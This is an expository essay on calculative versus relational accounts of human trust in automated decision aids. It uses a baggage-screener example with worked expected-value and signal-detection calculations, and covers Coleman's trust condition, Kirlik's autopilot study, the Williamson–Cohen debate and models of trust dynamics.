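# Calculative and relational accounts of trust in automated decision aids

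## Trust, reliance and the question in dispute

An automated decision aid gives a person an alert, score, diagnosis or recommendation but leaves the decision to that person. Examples include cockpit alarms, credit scores, diagnostic software and AI advisers. An aid's benefit depends partly on its accuracy and partly on how its users decide, in each case, whether to act on its output. Researchers usually explain those decisions through trust, but they disagree about what trust is. On the calculative account, trust is, or behaves like, a weighing of expected gains and losses. On the relational account, trust depends on social ties, roles, norms and institutions in ways that a weighing of personal gains and losses does not capture.

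An airport baggage screener checks X-ray images with software that flags some bags and passes the others. She can open a bag that the software passed or wave through one that it flagged, but on most days she follows the software. Perhaps she expects to gain by following it, because it finds things she would miss and she can't search every bag by hand. Perhaps the older screeners on her shift vouch for it. Or perhaps her supervisor told her to search every flagged bag, and she would do so even if she thought the software was worthless. Her behaviour would look the same in all three cases.

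The reason a baggage screener relies on the software matters to anyone who wants to change what she does. If she relies on it for the gains, honest figures on what it misses should make her check the bags it passes more carefully. If she relies on it because her colleagues vouch for it, the figures may have little effect until the colleagues change their minds. If she is following orders, someone has to change the orders.

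### The basic terms

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of research, cites a meta-analysis by Castaldo that gathered more than 300 definitions of trust from psychology, sociology and economics. One of the most cited definitions for work with machines comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, two engineers at the University of Iowa. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. The screener is uncertain because she has only an image of the bag's contents, and vulnerable because a missed weapon could kill people and end her career. Once the bag is open and she can see what is inside, she no longer needs to trust the software about it.

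Other definitions put trust closer to action. The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. As *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out, this makes trust an intention, whereas Lee and See define it as an attitude. *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) describes a still simpler definition, in which trusting just means choosing the risky option under uncertainty, and attributes it to the economist Oliver Williamson and the sociologist James Coleman, among others. On that definition, the screener trusts the software every time she lets an unflagged bag go, whatever her reasons. This favors the calculative account before any data are collected. Lee and See's definition leaves open where the attitude comes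 from, so both camps can use it.

Reliance is acting on what the aid reports, or on its silence. The screener relies mostly on its silence, by leaving bags unopened when the aid reports nothing. Trustworthiness is how well the aid actually serves the user's goals in a given situation, and calibration is the match between a person's trust and the aid's capability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds capability and distrust when it falls short.

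A person's trust can be about right on average and still be wrong in most particular cases. Suppose the software finds guns reliably but often misses blades. A screener with one moderate level of trust for the whole system will trust it too little on guns and too much on blades. This trust lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, because it doesn't track each function of the aid. They also define temporal specificity, which means that trust follows changes in the aid's capability over time, and resolution, which is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. People also trust each other for some things and not others. Kearns (2023), in *Contextual Trust*, a Stanford philosophy honours thesis, describes lending a car to a newly licensed friend, then limiting the loan to the suburbs after the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco.

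Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the field's terms for two errors in relying on automated aids. Misuse is relying on an aid when one should not, and disuse is rejecting it when one should rely on it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

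Both definitions contain the word "should", which researchers interpret differently. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) count any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance and any rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. That standard is easy to apply in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answer, but it is unfair to the screener. If the software is excellent but imperfect, and nothing in the image shows when it is wrong, following it is a sensible policy that will sometimes count as over-reliance. Judging her by what she could have known is fairer, but requires someone to establish what that was.

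### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See based their model on the work of the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour. The screener starts with beliefs about the software, such as that it caught a knife last week, that it flagged a harmless water bottle this morning, and that the trainer seemed competent. From these she forms an attitude, an evaluation with some feeling in it, and this attitude is her trust. It inclines her towards an intention, such as to search only the bags the software flags. Whether she acts on that intention depends on the length of the queue and how much work a search takes. What she then finds in the bags changes her beliefs, and the process starts again.

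People do not always rely on automation they trust. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, and others for whom the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also interfere. A screener may trust the software but trust her own eyes more, in which case she will rarely rely on it.

People can also rely on a system without trusting it. Raees and Papangelis note that a person might not trust a system highly and still have to rely on it. At work, the obvious cause is a mandate, meaning an organisation's or regulator's requirement to use, consult or follow an aid. Agreement can also be mistaken for reliance. If the screener spots the knife herself and the software flags the same bag, her search looks like reliance although the flag made no difference. Experimenters deal with this by having people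 decide once alone and again after seeing the advice, so that any change is visible. Of the 22 experimental studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a sequential protocol of this general kind. The screener doesn't make two separate decisions at work, though, so her employer's records would not contain the comparison. The review also found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices as participants. Colleagues, supervisors and professional roles probably played little part in most of the studies, which limits what they can show about the relational account.

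*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) studied students who could put questions to human experts or to AI systems. In think-aloud sessions and interviews, the students showed more trust in the experts but relied more on the AI. The paper argues that trust and reliance have different causes. In its account, the experts had the advantage in knowledge but the AI had the advantage in what the paper calls social affordances, so raising trust in the experts would not lead more students to consult them while those social barriers remained. Interviews of this sort can't show how common the pattern is, and choosing whom to ask is a different task from deciding whether to believe an alarm. Still, one clear case is enough to show that using a system does not imply trusting it.

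Lee and See conclude from earlier studies that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. They claim that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it, so a researcher who wants to know about both has to measure both.

### Where the two accounts come from

The contrast between calculation and relation is older than most work on AI advice. Roderick Kramer's review *Trust and distrust in organizations* (1999) covers both models of trust as rational choice and models that stress its social and relational side. *Normal acts of irrational trust* (Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005) connects the rational-choice perspective with the expectations that trust grows gradually, through carefully considered and repeated good experiences, and that an unexpected breach destroys it abruptly. Economists have a stricter version, which Furlong's *The Conceptualization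 of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* calls a purely calculative theory, in which people attach subjective probabilities to what others will do and try to keep down the cost of finding out more. Coleman's formula for when to place trust is the best-known example.

Kramer and Cook state the contrast more sharply in the opening chapter of *Trust and Distrust in Organizations*, a later book with nearly the same title as Kramer's review. They summarise the psychologist John Darley's work on employers and employees. In calculative trust, I trust you because I can see that honouring my trust is in your own interest, and because I can retaliate if you don't. Noncalculative trust comes from the social ties between us, and Darley thinks it explains better than calculation does when people feel betrayed. Philosophers have also emphasised betrayal. Kearns traces the idea to Annette Baier, who held in 1986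 that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, exposes a person to betrayal rather than just disappointment.

Neither half of Darley's contrast fits software without adjustment. The baggage software has no interest in keeping faith with the screener, and it would not mind if she retaliated. A calculative account of aids therefore has to leave out the other party's motives and work with accuracy, probabilities and stakes. If the software misses a gun, the screener may well feel betrayed, but more plausibly by the vendor who sold it or the manager who praised it than by the program. A relational account of aids can therefore concern either a person's relation to the aid itself or her relations with the people and institutions around it, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

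Human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, was already borrowing from theories of trust between people before Kramer's review appeared. Thomas Sheridan had suggested the parallel in the 1970s, and Muir developed it for operators and their decision aids from 1987 on. Mayer and his co-authors had named ability, integrity and benevolence as three grounds for trusting a person. Lee and See extended the parallel by giving each a counterpart for machines: performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (whether its way of working suits the task) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that). Benevolence changes the most, because the designers' intentions replace goodwill toward the user, and the user can only know those intentions if somebody tells her.

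How far ideas about trust between people can legitimately be applied to machines is partly an empirical question. *How and why humans trust*, a meta-analysis of trust between people, describes dealings with machines as similar to dealings with people but not identical. It adds that users often apply social rules to a computer even though they know it is not a person. One difference, according to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), is that people tend to start by assuming that automation is perfect, so their trust erodes quickly with any error. The same paper notes that recent work has begun to emphasise relational attributes and responsiveness alongside performance. Chiou and Lee's relational framework is an example of this work.

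Lee and See belong to neither camp. Their model includes reputation, gossip and organisational structure, and they repeat Kramer's observation that people trust engineers because of the training and regulation behind the role, regardless of what they know about the individual. But they remark that very little research on trust in automation had looked at such factors. This neglect seems to have continued. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), later authors cite Lee and See mostly for calibration, resolution and specificity, all of which concern one person's attitude to one system.

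### Three readings of each account

The claim that trust is best modelled as a calculation can mean at least three things: that people consciously calculate, that their behaviour fits a calculation whether or not they actually make one, or that they ought to calculate. The relational claim can be read in the same ways, as the screener's case shows.

| Reading | Calculative account | Relational account |
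| --- | --- | --- |
| Conscious | She weighs likely gains and losses before she acts on a flag. | She has her colleagues, her role or the norms of the checkpoint in mind when she acts. |
| Behavioural | Her choices shift with the software's accuracy and the stakes, as a calculation would have them shift. | Her choices shift with who vouches for the software and what her role demands, even while accuracy and stakes stay fixed. |
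| Normative | She ought to make the choice with the highest expected payoff. | She ought to give weight to obligations, roles and other people's word, beyond her own payoff. |

A finding can support one reading of the calculative account without supporting the others. An experienced screener might never think about probabilities and still respond to a change in the software's accuracy exactly as a statistician would recommend. That would count for the behavioural reading and against the conscious one. The reverse would be true if she weighed everything carefully but responded wrongly.

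The normative reading of the calculative account relies on an expected-value benchmark, which is the choice that maximises expected payoff given the aid's accuracy, the user's own information and the stakes. A screener who falls short of the benchmark does not refute it, because it defines how users should choose. *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust*, which concerns trust between people, distinguishes the normative role of expectations about reciprocation in deciding to trust from the question of whether people form those expectations accurately and use them optimally. There is reason to doubt that they do so in complex situations.

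On the relational side, one of the better arguments for the normative reading applies to trust in people but not to trust in machines. Kearns reports Richard Holton's example of shop owners who hire former petty criminals and trust them without any record of reliability, in order to draw them back into the moral community. Such trust makes sense even when the employees are unlikely to prove reliable. No screener has a comparable reason to trust a scanner. She may still owe something to her colleagues or her employer, and an argument that she ought to look beyond her own payoff would have to start from those obligations.

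The two behavioural readings are the hardest to tell apart, because the same conduct often fits both. In the volume that Kramer and Cook introduce, the political scientist Gary Miller analyses workplaces where supervisors relax their surveillance and workers put in extra effort. Miller argues that what looks like an exchange of gifts could equally be a rational response by each side to the other's implicit threat, since the supervisor can resume close surveillance and the workers can go back to the bare minimum. The screener who follows her colleagues' advice raises a similar problem. Their advice is a social influence, but it is also evidence about how well the software works, which any sensible calculation would include. To support the relational reading, a study has to show that the advice influences her more than its value as evidence would justify.

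Evidence that people do not calculate does not always support the relational account either. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), drawing on Kramer in *Models of interpersonal Trust*, also contrast a rational-choice tradition with an alternative, but their alternative is psychological rather than relational. A screener near the end of a long shift may follow the software out of habit or fatigue, neither calculating nor responding to anyone. An experiment that found her ignoring the odds would therefore not establish the relational account.

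## Trust as a calculation of gains and losses

To find out whether a screener ignores the odds, someone must first work out which choice is best given the odds. The calculative account does this with a formula that the sociologist James Coleman took from the logic of betting. He introduced it with a true story about Hambros, a London merchant bank. Late one Friday, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the bank because an Amsterdam shipyard was refusing to release his ship until it received £200,000. The manager of the bank's Norwegian department arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract or paperwork. Coleman's 1981/82 essay *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* treats this as both a clear case of trust and a bet. He repeated the case and the reasoning in *Foundations of social theory* (1990).

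The psychologist Morton Deutsch had studied trust through payoffs a generation earlier. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, describe his 1960 experiments, in which pairs of people played games like the prisoner's dilemma, where both players gain if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone loses to the one who defects. People with a cooperative attitude, which Deutsch encouraged by asking them to think of each other as partners, were more likely to cooperate. In 1962 he defined trusting behaviour as making oneself vulnerable to someone outside one's control, when one would lose more if that person abused the vulnerability than one would gain if they acted in good faith. Coleman dropped the requirement that the possible loss exceed the possible gain.

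### Coleman's condition

Suppose that a person who trusts gains G if the other party proves trustworthy and loses L if not, where she measures both against what she would have had by not trusting. Let p be the probability that the other party is trustworthy. Trusting then has an expected gain of pG and an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so she should trust when

pG > (1 − p)L

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives the form in which Coleman stated the condition:

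p/(1 − p) > L/G

On this account, a person has reason to trust when p/(1 − p) > L/G, where p is the probability that trusting will turn out well, L is the possible loss and G is the possible gain. If the two sides are equal, she has no reason to prefer either choice. Solving for p gives p > L/(G + L), so someone who could lose nine times what she could gain needs p to be above 90%.

For Hambros, the possible loss, L, was £200,000. The possible gain, G, was the shipowner's future business, which Coleman says the manager could not calculate precisely. If that business was worth £10,000, the manager needed a probability of repayment, p, above about 95%, or odds better than 20 to 1. Coleman thought that p is often the hardest of the three to know, and that this is why merchant bankers care so much about information. He also assumed that the person placing the bet neither likes nor dislikes risk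 for its own sake. Furlong adds that G and L should be measured in utility rather than money, so that they can include things like embarrassment.

For an automated aid, p is the probability that a particular message is right, given that the aid has produced it. This differs from the aid's overall accuracy. Silence counts as a message, so even the simplest alarm has two values of p, one for when it sounds and one for when it doesn't. G is what the user gains by following a correct message instead of doing what she would otherwise have done, and L is what she loses by following a wrong one.

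The formula applies easily to automated aids, but the kind of uncertainty changes. Hambros was uncertain about another person's honesty and ability to pay. Furlong separates uncertainty about what other people will choose to do from uncertainty about acts of nature, and a scanner's failure to detect a knife is more like an act of nature than a shipowner's default. Coleman also described trust as handing over resources that the other party can use for his own benefit, but the baggage software can't benefit from anything the screener could give it.

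### The screener's odds

Suppose that 2% of bags contain a threat, and that the software flags 90% of the threats and 5% of the harmless bags. Out of 10,000 bags, the results would on average be:

| | Threat | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

If the aid flags a bag, the chance of a threat is 180 out of 670, or about 27%. If it doesn't flag the bag, the odds that the bag is safe are 9,310 to 20, or 465.5 to 1.

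Suppose a search counts as a loss of 1 unit and always finds a threat if there is one, while a missed threat counts as a loss of 100. If the screener trusts the software when it raises no alarm and the bag is safe, she saves a search, so G is 1. If the bag holds a threat, she loses 100 but still saves the search, so L is 99. L/G is 99, well below 465.5, so she should leave the bag shut.

Now suppose that a missed threat costs 1,000. L/G rises to 999, which is more than 465.5, so she should search the bag even though the software passed it. The software misses the same threats as before, so a screener with well-calibrated trust would hold the same opinion of it in both cases but rely on it less in the second. A researcher who measured trust by counting the bags she leaves shut would wrongly conclude that she trusts the software less when a miss costs more.

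Calculative accounts differ on whether trust is the probability estimate or the bet based on it. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust in 1988 as a level of subjective probability, which is close to p. For Coleman, placing trust is the bet itself, which also depends on G and L. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, which is closer to Gambetta's probability, and distinguish it from reliance, which is closer to Coleman's bet.

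Flags give a different result. Acting on a flag means searching the bag, which loses 1 unit if the bag is harmless and gains 99 if it holds a threat (again taking the loss from a miss as 100). L/G is 1/99, or about 0.01, while the odds that the flag is right are 180 to 490, or about 0.37. She should therefore search, although nearly three out of four flags are false. Coleman's condition can be met even when she thinks the software is probably wrong. Nickel and Vaesen make the same point about relying on people. On this view, one only needs to think good performance is likely enough, given the stakes, to make relying worthwhile. Deutsch would not have counted acting on the flag as trust, because she has less to lose than to gain. By Raees and Papangelis's standard, each of the 490 false flags she acted on would count as over-reliance, although she was following the best available policy.

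This assumes that the screener has the same losses and gains as the airport. If her employer punishes missed weapons but not long queues, her L/G will be higher than the airport's, and she will search more bags than the airport wants.

### Her own eyes

So far the screener has ignored the X-ray image. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics and psychology that deals with telling signals from noise, gives a rule for adding it. She should ask how many times likelier this image would be if the bag held a threat than if it were harmless. This number is the likelihood ratio, and she should search when it exceeds

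(odds that the bag is harmless) × (cost of a needless search ÷ net cost of a missed threat)

The odds in this formula are the odds before she looks, so the software's message changes them. They are 49 to 1 with no software, 465.5 to 1 after silence and about 2.7 to 1 after a flag. The thresholds are then:

| What she knows before looking | Threshold if a miss costs 100 | Threshold if a miss costs 1,000 |
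| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the software | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| The software flagged the bag | 0.027 | 0.0027 |
| The software passed the bag | 4.7 | 0.47 |

When a miss means a loss of 100 and the software has passed the bag, she should search only if the image looks at least 4.7 times as likely to come from a threat as from a harmless bag. After a flag, she should search unless the image looks about 36 times as likely to come from a harmless bag as from a threat. So the best policy is to require more evidence from the image to go against the software than to agree with it.

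The gain from combining the two can be large. Suppose her impressions of threats and of harmless bags follow bell curves of equal width, with means two standard deviations apart, and a miss counts as a loss of 100 units. If she worked by eye alone with the best threshold, the airport would lose about 4,480 units per 10,000 bags to searches and missed threats. It would lose 2,670 if she followed the software alone, and about 1,800 if she used both and shifted her threshold as in the table.

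That last figure assumes, probably too generously, that her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Both work from the same X-ray image, and both may miss a knife lying edge-on. To the extent that they miss the same things, her impression that a bag the software has passed is clean is weaker evidence than the formula implies, and she should search more often.

### The cost of checking

The screener can also seek more information, for example by rotating the image or asking a colleague. Coleman thought that people seek information to move their estimate of p as far as possible from the critical point, where the decision could go either way. More exactly, information is worth the effort only if it might change the decision. If a miss means a loss of 100, odds of 465.5 to 1 are well above the required 99 to 1, and a rumour that the software is slightly worse than advertised should make no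 difference. If the loss were 450, the same rumour could change the decision.

Furlong reports an attempt by Humphrey and Schmitz to include the cost of safeguards and monitoring, S, in Coleman's condition:

(G − S)p > (1 − p)L

As written, the condition subtracts S only when the other party turns out to be honest. A screener spends effort on a second look whether or not the software was right, so her condition should be pG − (1 − p)L > S, where L is now the loss that checking fails to prevent. The second look must also save more than the effort it takes. Suppose it would catch half of the threats that the software missed and raise no false alarms. When the software has raised no alarm, the chance of a threat is about 0.2%, so if a miss counts as a loss of 100 units, a second look saves about 0.1 units on average. It is worth doing if it takes less than a tenth of the effort of a search.

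These sums need a value for p, and sometimes nobody has one. Nickel and Vaesen describe a poker player who can calculate the chance that her hand will lose in a fair game but has no good way to estimate the chance that the game is crooked. Airports face both kinds of uncertainty. A test on ten thousand bags can establish how often the software misses ordinary knives, but not how often it will miss a weapon that someone designs next year to defeat it. Möllering, who reviewed two decades of argument about trust and calculation, identified this unquantifiable uncertainty as a pivotal issue. The screener could use her best guess, as a defender of calculation might suggest, but the result would be only as reliable as that guess, and most of the reasoning would go into forming it. Her own experience may not help much, since she seldom learns about the threats she let through.

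### Why an accurate aid can go unused

The software in the example is fairly good, and there are still three reasons why a sensible screener might not use it.

The software's messages may not be able to change what a baggage screener does. If she has no other evidence and the loss from a missed threat is more than 466.5 units, she should search every bag whatever the software reports. If the loss is less than about 3.7 units, she shouldn't search even the flagged bags. The software is useful on its own only between those limits. Her own evidence may also already be good enough. If the image shows the outline of a pistol, a message from the software adds nothing.

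The remaining reason is that using an aid takes time and effort. If each missed threat counts as a loss of 100 units, the total loss for 10,000 bags is 10,000 units when she searches every bag and 2,670 when she searches only the flagged ones, including the missed threats. The software therefore saves about 0.73 units per bag. If the loss from logging in and waiting for each result were greater than that, she would do better to search every bag by hand.

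Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, analyzed a case of this kind. His aid was an autopilot, which takes over a task rather than offering advice, but the same reasoning applies. In a laboratory simulation, people flew a scout helicopter over a partly forested area to look for cargo and enemy craft, and typed commands to four friendly helicopters. An autopilot could fly the scout, but only at 75% of the top manual speed and with higher fuel use. The experimenters expected people who worked alone to switch it on whenever they had to type and to fly by hand otherwise.

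None of the five people who worked alone did this. Two left the autopilot on almost all the time, one hardly used it, and two switched back and forth regardless of whether they had anything to type. The most likely explanation is the setup time, since engaging the autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds and a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds.

Kirlik then calculated what they should have done. He used a Markov decision process, a standard method for finding the best policy when a system moves between states at random times. His model had four states, one for each combination of flying mode (manual or autopilot) and workload (something to type or nothing). Flying on autopilot earned 1 point per second, flying manually earned more or less depending on the pilot's skill, and a scout earned nothing while its pilot typed with the autopilot off. The model applied a penalty for each second an urgent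 command waited while the pilot set up the autopilot. Kirlik assumed that typing took 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between sessions.

Suppose a pilot earns 1.4 points per second flying by hand, with no penalty for delay. If he never uses the autopilot, he flies for four fifths of the time and averages about 1.1 points per second. If setup takes one second, he should switch the autopilot on for each typing session, which raises his average to 1.3. If setup takes more than seven seconds, he should never use the autopilot, because it can contribute only about 10 points during a typing session and he would lose nearly as many by not flying during an eight-second setup. When Kirlik imposed a high penalty for delay, switching the autopilot on was worthwhile only if setup took a second or less.

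Kirlik suggested that many of these people may have been acting appropriately, but his model does not prove that they were behaving optimally. There were only five of them, he could not measure the penalty for delay precisely, and he did not claim that anyone had done the calculation. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat every unused aid as a case of disuse. In Coleman's condition, making the autopilot more reliable would only have raised p, but the problem was that setup had removed most of G.

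### Does a calculation count as trust?

Kirlik's model explains when it makes sense to use an aid, and it has no variable for trust. The economist Oliver Williamson thought that explanations of business behaviour should generally leave out trust too. In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*, Williamson (1993) described and rejected the definition of trust as choosing the risky option, but Fetchenhauer and Dunning list him among those who define it that way.

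Williamson had two arguments, which are easy to confuse. One is that the word "trust" is redundant. On his reading of the Hambros story, the bank made the loan because it knew the shipowner better than anyone else did and had the best chance of winning his future business. Those facts explain the loan, and saying that the manager trusted the shipowner adds nothing to the explanation. It may also mislead, because most people take "trust" to mean something other than a favourable bet.

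His other argument is that "Calculative trust is a contradiction in terms." Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, reconstructs it from Williamson's definitions, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A calculating person knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, takes precautions that are worth their cost, goes ahead only if she expects a net gain, and picks the partner who offers the largest one.
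2. A person who genuinely trusts does not monitor the other party, excuses bad outcomes, and treats the relationship as all-or-nothing rather than judging it one deal at a time.
3. Calculation rules this out. A calculating person will monitor whenever monitoring is worth the cost, and she will reconsider the relationship whenever a better partner turns up.
4. Therefore nobody can trust in a calculative way.
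5. Business is calculative throughout, so trust exists only among family, friends and lovers, if it exists at all.

The weakest step in Williamson's argument is his description of genuine trust. Cohen doubts that trust has to be forgiving, since he might trust a neighbour to collect his sons from school and stop trusting her the first time she forgets. He also doubts that it has to be all-or-nothing, since he might trust his brother with everything except his car. Both qualities look like features of close relationships, which Williamson has attributed to trust in general.

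The claim that trust excludes monitoring is stronger. Nickel and Vaesen imagine a customer who hires a dredging company after studying its whole history, taking out insurance and planning to inspect every stage of the work. If trust is a bet, she has excellent grounds for trust, but it seems more natural to say that she no longer needs to trust the company very much. This is a difficulty for Coleman's view when the trusted party is a person. It is less of a difficulty for automated aids, because nobody thinks that testing a scanner shows a lack of faith in it, and an engineer would say that the screener is entitled to trust it because of the tests.

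An airport that compares vendors, tests its scanners every month and would replace them if something better came along fully fits Williamson's description of calculation. If his argument is sound, most research on trust in automation is about something other than trust and needs a new name. People could still be using calculation to decide whether to rely on aids. Williamson's whole case rests on the claim that calculation explains what people do in business, so it does not support the relational account, except perhaps its claim to the word "trust".

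Craswell (1993), in *On the Uses of "Trust"*, a comment on Williamson's article, gives the calculative account a purely behavioural reading and sees no need for Williamson's exception for close relationships. Friends may be right not to think about their friendship in terms of costs and benefits. But if they always act as a calculating person would, an outside analyst can model them "as if" they had calculated, and can disregard what they were thinking.

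The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the word "always". Whether people's actions match the calculation is an empirical question, and nobody checked in the Hambros case. As Cohen points out, Williamson never worked out the bank's expected return or showed that it justified the risk. The sociologist Karpik objects that Williamson takes for granted a common space of calculation and a shared view of the facts, and so confuses calculation with judgement. The baggage example makes the same assumptions, since it stipulates the 2%, the 90%, the 5% and the loss from a missed weapon. A real screener would have to judge most of these values herself.

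Mental states also matter more than Craswell allows. A screener who calculates gains and losses and one who copies her colleagues may search the same bags, but they would respond differently to new error rates.

In his reply, Cohen accepts that calculative trust is a contradiction but denies that this rules out trust in business. He separates what trust is from why a person trusts. On his definition, A trusts B to do something when A relies on B's commitment to do it. This relationship is moral because B wrongs A by breaking the commitment. But A's reasons for accepting the commitment can be entirely calculative. Suppose a firm drops its contractual safeguards against a supplier. If it does so only because the supplier stands to make a large profit by delivering on time, it is betting. If it also relies on the supplier's promise, it trusts the supplier, even if it decided to accept the promise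 after studying past deliveries and the money it would save. The two cases look the same from outside, so Cohen suggests finding out whether the parties gave up monitoring and contracts, and then interviewing them about their reasons.

This does show that calculation can lead to trust without being part of it. But there are fewer such cases than Cohen implies. He agrees with Williamson that monitoring is incompatible with trust, and a calculating firm will monitor whenever the benefits justify the cost. It can therefore have Cohen's kind of trust only where they don't. For many automated aids, monitoring is worth the cost, since a computer can log every alarm and every later discovery.

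A simpler obstacle is also that baggage software makes no commitments, so on Cohen's definition the screener can rely on it but cannot trust it. She can trust the engineer who certified it or the manager who promised to fix its faults, and she can base that trust on the test results she has seen. Cohen allows for commitments that come with a role, such as a taxi driver's commitment to take due care, and a certifying engineer's commitment is presumably one of these.

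### Encapsulated interest

Russell Hardin kept the calculation but tried to explain what is special about trusting a person. On his "encapsulated interest" view, I trust you when I believe that your interests include mine, so that you have reasons to look after me. Nickel and Vaesen explain that these reasons can be ordinary. You may want my business in future, face a penalty if you let me down, or be a fair-minded person. The Hambros manager could reason this way, since a shipowner who cheated a merchant bank would presumably find it hard to borrow in London again.

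Hardin's theory is about where p in Coleman's condition comes from. It does not answer the objection about the dredging company, because penalties and inspections still increase trust on Hardin's view. But it distinguishes trusting someone from merely predicting what they will do, since it ties trust to that person's motives.

Software has no motives, so the part of the theory about motives does not apply to automated aids. The theory's structure is most of what still applies. Hardin described trust as a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X, and this still holds when B is a scanner and X is finding guns. The screener can also still estimate p, but only from the scanner's performance.

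The screener can still reason from the vendor's interests, and sometimes she should. If the vendor loses its contract when a weapon gets through but faces no penalty for false alarms, it has good reason to set the software to flag many bags. A screener who knew this could infer, before seeing any figures, that the software is probably reliable when it doesn't flag a bag and that a flag doesn't mean much. The vendor's interests would overlap with the passengers' interest in safety but not with her interest in a short queue. Hardin's theory can still be useful to her here, but it describes her trust in a company, and the company's interests are only indirect evidence about the software.

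## How trust changes with experience of an aid

An aid's record is the most direct evidence about it. A screener who works with the baggage software for a month searches hundreds of flagged bags and finds out how many held a threat. If her trust is an estimate of how often the software is right, each search should change it by an amount that is calculable in principle. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested this by asking people to rate their trust repeatedly while an aid succeeds and fails.

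### The pasteurisation experiments

Later researchers still build on a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. These controllers operated the equipment rather than giving advice, but participants still had to decide when to rely on them.

Each person completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust crept up while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray described this with a time-series equation, which in simplified form is

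trust now = a × (trust after the last trial) + b × (the plant's output) − c × (1 if there was a fault, 0 if not) + error

The first term carries part of the previous trial's trust into the current one. If a is 0.6 and a fault lowers the rating by 2 points, then 1.2 points of that loss remain after the next trial and 0.72 after the one after that, provided nothing else changes. In the experiments in Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the effects of a fault also lasted several trials.

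Trust alone did not determine who would use the controllers. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises Lee and Moray's 1994 rule that operators use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and take manual control when the reverse is true. In the dissertation, a time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. The biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. *Trust in automation. Part II* reports similar experiments in process control, in which operators monitored the automation less the more they trusted it.

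The rule looks like a calculation. If trust is my estimate of the controller's chance of success and self-confidence is my estimate of my own, picking the larger one gives me the best chance of success, but it gives me the best expected outcome only if a failure does the same damage either way. If the controller's mistakes spoil a whole batch and mine spoil a few litres, I should switch it on only if I trust it much more than myself, and the rule doesn't account for that. Later modellers have made the comparison more elaborate. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes one model that treats the choice between manual and automatic control as a random process influenced by earlier choices, and that reproduces several nonlinear relations between trust, self-confidence and reliance.

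### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, replaced the linear equation with a running count. The user behaves as if she keeps one total for the aid's successes, α, and one for its failures, β. Both start above zero, to represent what she expected before she first used it. Her predicted trust is

trust = α/(α + β)

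Each success adds wₛ to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The two totals define a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability, and trust is the mean of that distribution. If wₛ and w_f both equal 1, this matches Bayes' rule for estimating a fixed success rate.

Suppose a screener starts with the equivalent of 4 successes and 2 failures, so her trust is 4/6, or 0.67. Ten more successes raise it to 14/16, or 0.875. A single failure then lowers it by an amount that depends on how heavily she counts that failure.

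| | A failure counts the same as a success | A failure counts three times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust after ten successes | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Trust after one failure | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Successes needed to get back to 0.875 | 7 | 21 |

In this model, each new outcome changes trust less as the record grows. With equal weights, the failure lowers the screener's trust by about 5 points out of 100 after ten successes but by less than 1 point after a hundred. In a linear equation like Lee and Moray's, a fault has the same immediate effect however long the record is. The model's weakness is that it assumes the aid never changes. If a bad update made the software fail ten times in a row after those hundred successes, the model would still put her trust at about 90 out of 100, although a real screener would surely have complained by then.

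The weights also determine where trust ends up. If the aid is right a fraction r of the time, trust approaches

r × wₛ / (r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f)

When successes and failures have equal weight, trust settles at the aid's reliability, r. If a screener gives each failure three times the weight of a success, her trust in software that is right 90% of the time will settle at 0.75, and further experience will not bring it closer to 0.9.

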